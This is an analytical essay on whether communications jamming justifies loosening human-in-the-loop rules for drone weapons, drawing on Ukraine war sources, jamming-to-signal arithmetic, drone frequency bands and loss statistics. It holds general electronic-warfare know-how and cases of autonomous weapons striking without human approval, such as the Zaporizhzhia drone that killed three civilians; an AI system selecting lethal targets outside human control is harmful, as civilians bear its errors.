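# Communications jamming as an argument against human-in-the-loop requirements for weapons

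## Control links, jamming and degrees of human control

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that an operator flies into a target while watching video from its camera. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, described the common type in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. It has four propellers, measures seven to twelve inches along each side and carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The operator wears virtual-reality goggles and may sit 10 kilometres away.

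Suppose such a drone is diving towards a supply truck, and the operator is keeping the truck in the centre of the video picture. Static appears and within a second covers the whole picture. The operator can still move the controls but no longer knows where the drone is pointing. If the drone has also stopped receiving commands, the controls do nothing. Momentum carries the drone on for a moment, and with luck it still hits the truck.

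*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Russian jammers stopped two attempts in a row by a pilot flying ordinary attack quadcopters at the same position in Borysivka, an occupied Ukrainian village on the Russian border. Many people argue from such failures that no rule should require a weapon to wait for its operator's decision before attacking, since the enemy can cut the operator off.

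### What the control link carries

The control link between the operator and the drone consists of two radio streams. One carries commands from the handset to a receiver on board, and the other carries video from a transmitter on board to the goggles. The operator needs both at once and almost without delay. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports from Ukrainian drone workshops that the difference between a video delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can determine whether a front-line attack succeeds.

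A cheap FPV drone has almost no backup if it loses its control link. The drones Jajcay describes had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial navigation, which works out a craft's position from its own movements. The operator navigated by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, who watched the drone's video and pictures from other reconnaissance aircraft. Steering, navigation and judgement about what to hit all depended on the link, so losing it stopped all three.

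The link can fail without enemy action. A hill or tall building between operator and drone blocks the signal, and so does ordinary clutter when the drone descends near the ground, where most targets are. Jajcay recalls operators who worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it there. This was a poor way to hit a doorway or a basement entrance. Much of what people say about jamming therefore applies to lost links in general, though an enemy can place a jammer where it does the most harm.

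### Jamming, spoofing and deceiving the camera

Jamming drowns a radio signal in stronger interference so that the receiver cannot read it. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled. If an operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer is 100 metres from it, and both transmit with equal power in all directions, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the operator's. Antennas and terrain change this figure a good deal, but a jammer beside the thing it protects has the advantage of being closer to an approaching drone. Commands are therefore most likely to fail in the last stretch of the flight, when the operator needs them most. The New York Times found jammers to be standard equipment around command bunkers and artillery positions, and on expensive vehicles such as tanks and rocket launchers.

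Video travels from the drone to the operator, so the jammer has to overpower the operator's receiver. Schwennesen describes Russian jammers that scan wide bands of frequencies from high ground well behind the front. Most front-line drones send analogue video, which takes up a broad slice of spectrum at fairly high power and is easy to find and swamp. In Schwennesen's account, Ukrainian command channels have held up better than the video, and an engineer there explained that the Russians try to fill the pilot's goggles with "snow" rather than seize the drone. The operator may then still have working controls but be unable to see where to steer.

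Satellite navigation and the command link are separate radio systems and can be attacked separately. A GPS receiver works out its position from faint satellite signals. An enemy can jam those signals, so that the receiver cannot find its position, or spoof them, sending false signals that make it calculate the wrong one. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) classes jamming of the command link as an attack on the drone's connection to its command centre, and GPS spoofing as an attack on how the drone itself functions. Spoofing can pull a drone off its route and even let the attacker steal it. But the operator of a spoofed drone still has video and controls, and can notice that a landmark such as a river is in the wrong place. Many short-range FPV drones carry no satellite navigation because their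 makers assume it will not work near the front, so GPS spoofing does not affect them.

A defender can also deceive the drone's camera rather than jam its radio. An inflatable tank or a camouflage net does this cheaply. Yu and colleagues describe a more technical method, in which the attacker feeds the drone false video. The control link may work perfectly throughout, but a human operator can still misread the picture. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided that its developers keep supplying it with fresh battlefield data as the enemy's tricks change.

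Of these attacks, only jamming the control link removes the human. A spoofed position or a plywood tank still leaves a person in place, who may notice the deception or be fooled by it. Electronic warfare is the military use of radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an enemy, and the defence against such use. It includes attacks on both control links and satellite navigation, so a count of drones lost to electronic warfare may include some whose operators were still connected.

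### In, on and out of the loop

If the drone that was diving at the truck carried a small computer that could recognise vehicles, the same drone could be used with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it.

With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack a target until a human approves that attack. A drone's software may draw a box around a truck and suggest it as a target, but the operator must approve the strike. If jamming cuts the link before the drone receives that approval, it cannot attack.

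With a human on the loop, the drone starts the attack by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. Jamming removes the operator's ability to call off the attack, but the attack continues unless the designers have programmed the drone to turn away when it loses contact. They have to choose this response, called lost-link behaviour, in advance. If a weapon is programmed to carry on, it has a human on the loop only until the enemy jams the link.

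With onboard target selection, the human is out of the loop entirely and the operator's role ends at launch. Before launch, someone sets which kinds of vehicle the drone may attack, in what area and for how long. Within those limits, the drone finds the truck, or a different truck, and selects it for attack. Cutting the control link does not affect the attack, because the drone does not need the link to carry it out.

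United States policy uses different terms, which come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates the semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop and full autonomy with a human out of the loop. Weapons with a human on the loop count as supervised autonomous weapons, because they can select and engage targets without an operator's approval.

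The two vocabularies match only roughly. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets the operator select a "specific target group" as well as a single target, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the directive does not specify how narrow such a group must be. An operator who selects a formation of tanks may leave the weapon some choice among them. A semi-autonomous weapon also does not need a person to steer it. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles and homing munitions that lock on after launch, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted. Terminal lock-on, in which a human picks a target on the screen and onboard software steers the weapon to it even if the link is lost, also fits the category.

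These labels describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission on its own. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security, which describes the case, concludes that autonomy depends on the choice to let a system act alone as well as on its capacity to do so. Weapons have had this capacity for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

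### Flying alone and choosing alone

"Autonomous drone" can mean a drone that navigates by itself or one that finds its own target. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the word "autonomous" should be applied to functions instead of whole weapons. They use a military model that divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software may handle one step and leave the next to a person. Engineers in Ukraine talk about autonomy in a similar way. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" describes what exists now as "task-level autonomy", giving automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance as examples.

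The autopilot of Russia's Tyuvik drone needs neither satellite navigation nor contact with a pilot. According to Russian drone experts, it relies on image recognition and map data that the crew loads before launch. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the developers' description, in which operators still determine the target and the drone then strikes it autonomously. Jamming every frequency around a Tyuvik therefore does not take the choice of target away from a human, because the operators have already made it.

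Jamming is a good reason to build this kind of autonomy, and few people object to it. CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex recalled a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." His account strongly supports letting software steer a drone to its target, but it doesn't address who should choose the target.

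The dispute is over whether machines should select targets. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". Lundgren and Wood take no side on whether such weapons are permissible, but they consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a human has identified than to find one itself.

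The two are similar in engineering terms. An opinion piece that the Kyiv Post discussed in January 2025 noted that a drone that combines autonomous navigation with automatic target recognition can attack with no human input. It is uncertain whether anyone has fielded such a drone. The New York Times wrote in December 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. In July 2026, Just Security described Russia's V2U as reportedly able to do so, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published the same month, said that no one had achieved full automation and that the V2U had come closest.

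### The jamming argument

Critics of human-in-the-loop requirements argue that an enemy can jam the control link at the moment of attack, making a weapon that must wait for a human decision useless. They conclude that armed forces should drop or loosen these requirements and let the weapon select targets itself when its operator cannot.

CSIS calls the control link a "tether" and the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. It warns that if the link is cut, most of them will fall out of the sky or drift off course. It proposes a machine that plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. Route planning and navigation without GPS deal with the falling and drifting, but finding the target is a further step that needs its own justification. The Congressional Research Service puts the military case more cautiously, as a belief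 that autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications have failed and traditional systems may not work.

The argument matters in practice because drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and because governments are reworking the rules. On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2026, their group of experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that covers systems able to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

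## The jamming argument, premise by premise

An enemy's ability to cut a control link does not by itself show that weapons should be free to attack without a human decision. The jamming argument needs five premises to get there:

1. Enemies often cut the control link when it matters.
2. No link that a force can afford would survive.
3. A force can meet a human-in-the-loop requirement only over a live link.
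4. A weapon acting on its own is harder to defeat than one that needs its operator.
5. A weapon that stops when cut off is worse than one that carries on.

Therefore, armed forces should drop or loosen human-in-the-loop requirements.

If enemies seldom cut the link between operator and weapon, the human-in-the-loop requirement does little to limit the weapon and there is no need to drop it. If a better radio or a fibre-optic cable can keep the operator connected at an affordable price, the military should buy that instead. If the operator can approve a target before the link fails, the weapon can finish the attack without breaking the rule. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, distinguishes human judgment about using force from live control of the weapon. If the enemy can fool the software as easily as jam the radio, removing the human gains nothing. If weapons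 that continue without an operator tend to hit the wrong things, they should stop when the link fails.

The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, since a force might want to remove the human for other reasons, such as people being slow or scarce. Because the argument needs all five premises, it is weaker than it looks when each is considered alone. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. In practice they aren't independent, and their truth varies with the weapon and the place. For example, a jammer that cuts an FPV drone's video feed has no effect on a missile that needs no radio after launch.

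### How much the argument is meant to prove

The most modest conclusion people draw is that no rule should require a human in the loop for every weapon. One kind of weapon for which all five premises hold would establish this. Armed forces already act on this conclusion because of speed. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, can select and fire on targets without a human approving each shot.

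Showing that rules should allow exceptions when communications are denied is harder, because the premises must then hold across all the situations the exception covers, and someone has to define "denied". An exception could cover a whole front where a commander expects jamming, or only a drone whose signal has dropped. The broader version would permit many more attacks without human approval.

The strongest conclusion is that weapons should be free to choose targets whenever they lose contact with their operators. This requires the premises to hold wherever the weapon might fly, including over a town, where the claim that carrying on is better than stopping is hardest to defend. It would also give the enemy some control over when the weapon chooses its own targets, since turning on a jammer would trigger this. The loss of a drone to jamming over an empty field supports an exception for empty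 fields, but provides very little evidence about what a drone should do over a town.

### Who has made the argument

American military planners were imagining weapons that operate without human decisions before jamming became a leading reason for them. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes a 2003 US Joint Forces Command study that foresaw, based on rapid advances in technology, "a world in which humans need not be in the decision loop".

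Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked in international law at the US Naval War College, were answering Human Rights Watch's November 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They predicted that the United States would stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. Remote aircraft need large crews, at least 55 people for one Predator drone by some estimates, and human operators might be too slow for future combat. An enemy could also jam the satellite link that the aircraft needs to operate. Schmitt and Thurnher had large aircraft in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a small drone on a short radio link.

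Their legal defence is more careful than their prediction. They separate whether a weapon is lawful at all from whether a particular use of it is lawful. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert but unlawful on a road that both use. The law also requires attackers to choose the means likely to do civilians the least harm, provided they give up no military advantage. So a force may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians, be as likely to succeed and pose no significant risk to its operator.

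Jamming matters to this test because it can rule out the human-controlled weapon. If a piloted drone cannot reach the target, its lower risk to civilians no longer counts against using an autonomous weapon. The other legal limits still apply. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that heavy electronic warfare may leave an autonomous weapon unable to identify its target with confidence, and they argue that it should then hold fire wherever a reasonable human attacker would. Their article is a good argument against a total ban and allows exceptions where few civilians are present, but it doesn't support letting weapons choose targets whenever the link fails.

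In *Letting Go of the Loop*, a paper for the Naval War College, Major John Heins of the US Air Force (2018) called a requirement for live human control "incompatible with a contested electromagnetic spectrum". He pointed out that an enemy can jam a control link or use it to track or hijack the weapon. He proposed replacing the link with mission command, in which a commander explains the aim of an operation and trusts subordinates to act on it when they cannot ask for orders. The military would train and test autonomous weapons in a similar way, and use them first for defense to build trust in them. He also suggested that a weapon might keep a passive antenna to listen for an abort code, although a jammer could presumably drown out that signal too.

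The comparison with subordinates is limited because a soldier who is out of contact can still refuse an unethical order or feel compassion for a civilian. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that automation removes these restraints.

Kelsey Atherton, a reporter for the trade publication C4ISRNET, also made the argument in 2018. Atherton wrote that American remote pilots had been able to work as they did only because no hostile aircraft contested the sky and nobody interfered with their signals. The article quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as saying that humans would be unable to keep up with new electronic warfare systems. Work was talking about machines that scan for and jam signals, so his remark doesn't directly bear on who should approve an attack. A more relevant remark came from Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory,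 who said that congestion and enemy interference would make remote operation challenging.

Yet the same article contains some evidence that the human need not be removed. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, described CODE, a Pentagon research programme that developed software for groups of drones working under heavy interference. Its developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits per second for messages back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s modem. Scharre thought this could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object every other second, or roughly 12 kilobytes a picture. A human might therefore still be able to approve a target over a link too poor for flying a drone by video.

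Since the war in Ukraine began, people have often framed the argument as one about survival. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, said in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because he thinks operators face so much pressure to defer to the machine that their control is an illusion. That objection doesn't depend on jamming and would apply equally if the communications link worked perfectly.

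Ukraine has not accepted jamming as a reason to drop human-in-the-loop requirements. Its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify the target, according to UNITED24 Media. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, says that ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 and hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. As of August 2026, his account was the only evidence that such an attack had killed soldiers.

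### Different reasons for removing the human

The version based on effectiveness depends most on jamming. The argument is that a weapon that loses contact with its operator wastes the attack, so a force that wants more hits should let it continue. Its strength depends on how many drones jamming defeats and whether something cheaper than onboard target selection would restore the hit rate. Terminal lock-on would recover at least some of the lost attacks.

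Others want to protect their own troops. Atherton wrote that machines that can work without a communications link would spare soldiers from entering the same danger, and a January 2025 commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point described Ukraine's shift towards uncrewed systems for the most dangerous tasks. CSIS found that Ukraine wants fewer of its soldiers in direct combat, but that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage. Remote control already provides much of this safety, so jamming strengthens the case for autonomy only where a force would otherwise have to send a person, or move the operator closer to the front to get a stronger signal.

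A shortage of soldiers is a separate reason for autonomy, though it often comes up alongside safety. In The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that military planners short of people see Ukraine's autonomous Hornet drones as a breakthrough, but Alpert considers them a warning. Drones that need less attention would save labour even without jamming.

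Another concern is an enemy that does not require a human in the loop. Heins feared that an adversary would automate killing to act faster than American forces could respond, leaving the United States no choice but to do the same. Euromaidan Press reported that Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, predicted that his country must win the race for full autonomy by 2027. These are reasons for a country not to bind itself alone, but they are much weaker against a rule that both sides keep. Heins himself recommended that the United States support an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Grey and Segerie also warn that competition creates pressure to cut corners on safety testing, and a poorly tested weapon is more likely to be easy to defeat.

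The humanitarian version of the argument is that a guided weapon does less harm than one that crashes at random. A drone that loses contact with its operator while diving over a busy street is still carrying explosives, and letting software steer it into a military vehicle might be safer than leaving it unsteered. But a random crash is the worst way for the attack to end, and designers could prevent it by making the drone turn away or disarm itself. Terminal lock-on would also prevent it.

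Schmitt and Thurnher make the broader humanitarian claim that banning autonomous weapons could put more civilians at risk, because such a weapon might have better sensors than a human-controlled one, or make better decisions in a dangerous and fast-changing place. They offered this as a possibility, when they believed that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 is evidence against the humanitarian version's claim that guidance software prevents drones from coming down in the wrong place. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the drones were completely beyond their operators' control and used software trained to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing all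 of them. A single strike is not enough to establish whether such drones make more errors than piloted ones, but this drone came down in the wrong place even though software was guiding it.

### The case for keeping a human decision

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, accepts much of the jamming argument. Its April 2026 paper to Congress calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that loses its link goes inert unless it can continue the mission alone. ARI also uses these facts to argue for caution. A weapon's mistakes are hardest to stop when the link is gone, because nobody can notice that it has chosen the wrong target or recall it.

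ARI does not think current software is reliable enough for this. Its example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to find objects of interest in drone footage and other images. The training data came at first from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans used Maven to monitor the movement of refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use, and the programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. The software was working normally, but on scenes unlike those in its training data. ARI warns that a targeting system used on unfamiliar scenes can give confident wrong answers that neither the operator nor the system will detect. An enemy who studies the system can also cause such errors deliberately.

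ARI also rejects the compromise of keeping a human on the loop. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado after an operator had less than ten seconds to react. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. When a tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, the system automatically fired on a second friendly aircraft. Like Hoskins, ARI believes that people under pressure tend to defer to machines, but it concludes that they need more time to decide.

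ARI therefore asks Congress to require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, with notice to Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the figures may not apply well to combat. Five seconds also looks short given ARI's own statement that with ten seconds or less, the difference between the Patriot's automatic and manual modes became meaningless. ARI defends the figure as a bare minimum.

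A five-second window does not help an operator who cannot see the target or send an answer. ARI replies, following Scharre, that humans need only authorise the target and can leave the steering to the weapon, as they do with "fire and forget" missiles. That works if the operator finds the target before the link fails. For a weapon that has to find its own target after losing contact, a commander would need to grant a waiver in advance. ARI's proposal is therefore compatible with exceptions for denied communications, but not with a general freedom for weapons to choose targets when cut off. How much of the rule would still apply in practice depends on how often waivers are granted, and commanders facing daily jamming would have reason to keep asking for them.

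Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, worries about this kind of pressure. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force, non-combatants and collateral damage. She thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on one battlefield within a few years. Someone could accept everything the jamming argument claims about radio links and still share her fear. Each exception to human control might be reasonable when a commander grants it, but together the exceptions could leave few targeting decisions to people.

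Some opponents would require human control even if autonomous weapons caused less harm. Grey and Segerie describe the view that taking a human life requires a human moral agent, whatever the consequences. Someone who holds this view would rather a jammed weapon stopped, even if it could have attacked successfully, and so rejects the fifth premise however well the software performs. But armed forces already delegate some life-and-death decisions to automated air defences, which is a difficulty for this view.

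Writers also disagree about who answers for a mistake. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a human always does, because someone programs the weapon and decides to launch it. An operator commits a war crime by sending a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies that international law governs human decisions and fails to cover weapons that adapt as they operate. He wants rules that do not depend on finding an individual who intended the harm. The three civilians who died in Zaporizhzhia were not the target, but Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, which would place the blame on the people who set the drones' task.

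## How often jamming cuts the operator off

The jamming argument starts from the claim that enemies often cut the control link when it matters. For small radio-controlled drones, this claim has a basis in physics, because the operator's signal is weakest relative to the jammer's at the end of the flight. It is harder to establish how often the link fails. Most published figures come from people with a stake in the answer, and few measure the same thing.

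### Why the link fails near the target

A drone's receiver picks up the operator's commands and the jammer's noise together, and it loses the commands when the noise is too much stronger. For equal antennas in open air, the ratio between the two is:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Suppose an operator 10 kilometres from a drone transmits at 1 watt, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power and is a tenth as far away, so the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone is 10 × 10², or 1,000. When the drone is 100 metres from the jammer, the operator is 100 times as far away as the jammer, and the ratio rises to 100,000.

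If the jammer stands 11 kilometres from the operator, directly along the drone's path, its noise is as strong as the operator's commands when the drone has flown only 2.6 kilometres. At 5 kilometres the noise is about seven times as strong, and at 10 kilometres, with 1 kilometre left to the jammer, it is 1,000 times as strong. Whether the link survives depends on how much noise the radio can tolerate. A radio that hops among 100 channels tolerates more, because a jammer that covers them all evenly puts only a hundredth of its power on the channel in use. The ratio at 10 kilometres would then be 10, but it would climb back to 1,000 in the last 100 metres.

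Ukrainian drone makers have also moved their radios to frequencies that fewer jammers cover. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre that draws on 38 interviews, reports that FPV drones mostly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Covering that range takes many more jammers, and Molloy found persistent gaps in jamming coverage along the front.

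For the video, what matters is how far the drone and the jammer are from the operator, who receives it. In the same example, a drone sending video at 1 watt from 10 kilometres away faces a ratio of only about 8, because the jammer is 11 kilometres from the operator's goggles. A small jammer beside the target should therefore cut the commands well before it cuts the video. In Ukraine, however, the video has been easier to jam than the commands, partly because of the high-ground jammers and analogue signals that Schwennesen described, which this example leaves out.

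Jammers can also operate away from the target. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that Russian forces were placing them along the front line, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Pilots had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. A drone that loses contact this early may not have reached a target for its operator to approve.

### Losing the link without a jammer

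The radio signals that FPV drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so a solid obstacle can block them. If a truck is parked 100 metres behind a 15-metre-tall apartment block and the operator is 10 kilometres away on the other side, a drone diving on the truck drops out of the operator's line of sight while it is still about 15 metres up.

Over flat ground or sea, the curve of the Earth eventually has the same effect. Radio waves bend slightly around it, and their range in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√antenna height + √drone height), with both heights in metres. An operator with a 3-metre mast can keep contact with a drone 10 kilometres away almost down to the ground. At 30 kilometres, the operator loses contact when the drone flies below about 30 metres, and at 50 kilometres, below about 110 metres. The horizon therefore matters little to an FPV pilot but a great deal to anyone attacking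 supply roads far behind the front.

A satellite link isn't limited by the horizon, but it can fail in other ways. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Raid regiment, says in the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that the Hornet strike drone, which communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal, can lose its signal in a sharp turn or a steep dive. Such drones often attack in a steep dive.

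A crew can often foresee these failures, whereas an enemy can switch on a jammer without warning. A pilot who knows that a building will block the signal can approach from another side.

### One drone team's record

The most detailed public figures come from Jajcay, who kept statistics on his team's flights in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The last row of this table is the remainder, which would include pilots who missed, drones that flew into trees or power lines, and batteries that died in flight.

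| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jammers brought it down without warning | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

Enemy jamming was the largest cause of failure, accounting for slightly more than half of all failures. If the drones it brought down had otherwise done as well as the rest, the hit rate without it would have been about 62 percent. Enemy jamming therefore prevented roughly three of every ten hits the team might have made. Ukrainian jammers and other drones' signals caused about another 6 percent of flights to fail. A perfect link would have prevented those failures too, but not the failures of drones that reached their targets and did not explode.

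The table covers only drones that took off. About a quarter of all the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most commonly in the radio receiver or the video transmitter, so some control links failed before the enemy could jam them. The team also turned down missions because of weather, technical problems or interference. Jajcay put the success rate at between 20 and 30 percent with those missions included, which implies that the team declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. He doesn't say how many it declined because of jamming, so the share of attacks that jamming prevented could be well above 31 percent.

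Some of the losses were avoidable, because commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly operating in the target area. Jajcay wrote that flying became "effectively impossible" once jammers were on, so his 31 percent partly reflects how often the team flew into active jamming. The chance that a given jammer would stop a given drone was apparently much higher.

This is also one team's experience over six months, and Jajcay does not give the number of flights. It is not always clear what brought a drone down, because a pilot whose goggles fill with static may not be able to tell whether the cause is a jammer, a hill, another team's drone or a failing transmitter.

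### Larger figures and what they count

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, according to UAS Vision. RUSI also reported roughly one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributed the drone losses to counter-drone weapons as well as jamming, so not all 10,000 were lost to jamming.

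In August 2023, the head of Ukraine's state communications service, Yuri Shchyhol, put losses at 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or about 1,300 a month. Business Insider wrote in *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) that it was unclear whether RUSI had overstated the losses or Ukrainian officials were playing them down. Part of the difference between the two estimates may be because Shchyhol counted only reconnaissance drones.

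Neither number is a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many drones flew, and the figures for that are also poor. Molloy puts Ukraine's monthly use at about 10,000 drones in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025. But CSIS reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or more than 160,000 a month. The two sources seem compatible only if Ukraine left most of its drones unused. A count of losses is even less informative for FPV drones, because a successful attack also destroys the drone.

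Ukrainian figures for jamming Russian drones have the same problem. In 2026, the 413th Raid regiment said its electronic warfare operators had stopped 696 Russian drones in 19 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. Of these, 646 were FPV drones, or about 34 a day. If the regiment counted correctly, this is good evidence that jamming still worked against many Russian drones. But the regiment did not say how many drones flew against it, so the 646 could be most of them or a small fraction.

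A Ukrainian representative quoted in Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems* gave a rate, but "aerial targets" is a broad category that may include weapons with no operator to cut off. The Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, normally flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reported ISW's figures from late 2024 for Shaheds and decoys that Ukrainian electronic warfare had kept from reaching their targets. Attacks on satellite navigation probably stopped most of these drones. The figures are evidence that weapons without operators are also vulnerable to electronic warfare, but they don't measure how often it cuts an operator off from a weapon.

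Hit rates are more useful, although they also reflect failures that jamming didn't cause. CSIS estimated that drones without autonomous navigation succeed about 10 to 20 percent of the time, and that Ukrainian forces often needed eight or nine of them for one target. It blamed both jamming and a lack of operator skill. CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Companies that sell autonomous navigation have a commercial reason to describe manual flying as less successful than it was.

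EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* relays a similar number from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, in which a Russian front-line counter-drone unit said that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones around Bakhmut did not reach their targets. The headline mentions only electronic warfare, but the unit also cited distance and high ground that blocked the signal. A counter-drone unit has good reason to exaggerate its success, so its agreement with CSIS does not add much.

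Jajcay's 43 percent is two to four times the CSIS estimate, and differences in pilot skill may explain some of the gap. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability, so two teams facing the same jammer could report very different results. The figures make it likely that piloted FPV drones failed more often than they succeeded and that jamming was a major reason, though only Jajcay's record separates jamming from the other causes.

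### Whether the link fails when it matters

An average over all flights could understate the problem if the enemy concentrates jamming on the most important ones. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes how some of Ukraine's more successful assault units jam heavily just before and during an assault to keep enemy drones away from the advancing troops. A defender who relies on radio-controlled drones would therefore be most likely to lose them at the moment of attack, when they would be most valuable.

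Jamming also disrupts the jamming side's own drones, which discourages commanders from leaving jammers on all day. Watling reports that units must coordinate their jamming with their own operations, sometimes down to a single platoon, and that an operation can fail if they don't. During the assaults he describes, Ukrainian troops rely more on unguided artillery because their own FPV drones are hard to use.

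The enemy can also weaken the link by attacking the operator. Watling found that attacks on drone crews have forced them further back, and that most FPV kills now occur within 3 kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side. Distance makes the link easier to jam. Under the formula, doubling the distance between the operator and the drone quadruples the jamming-to-signal ratio, even if the jammer stays where it is.

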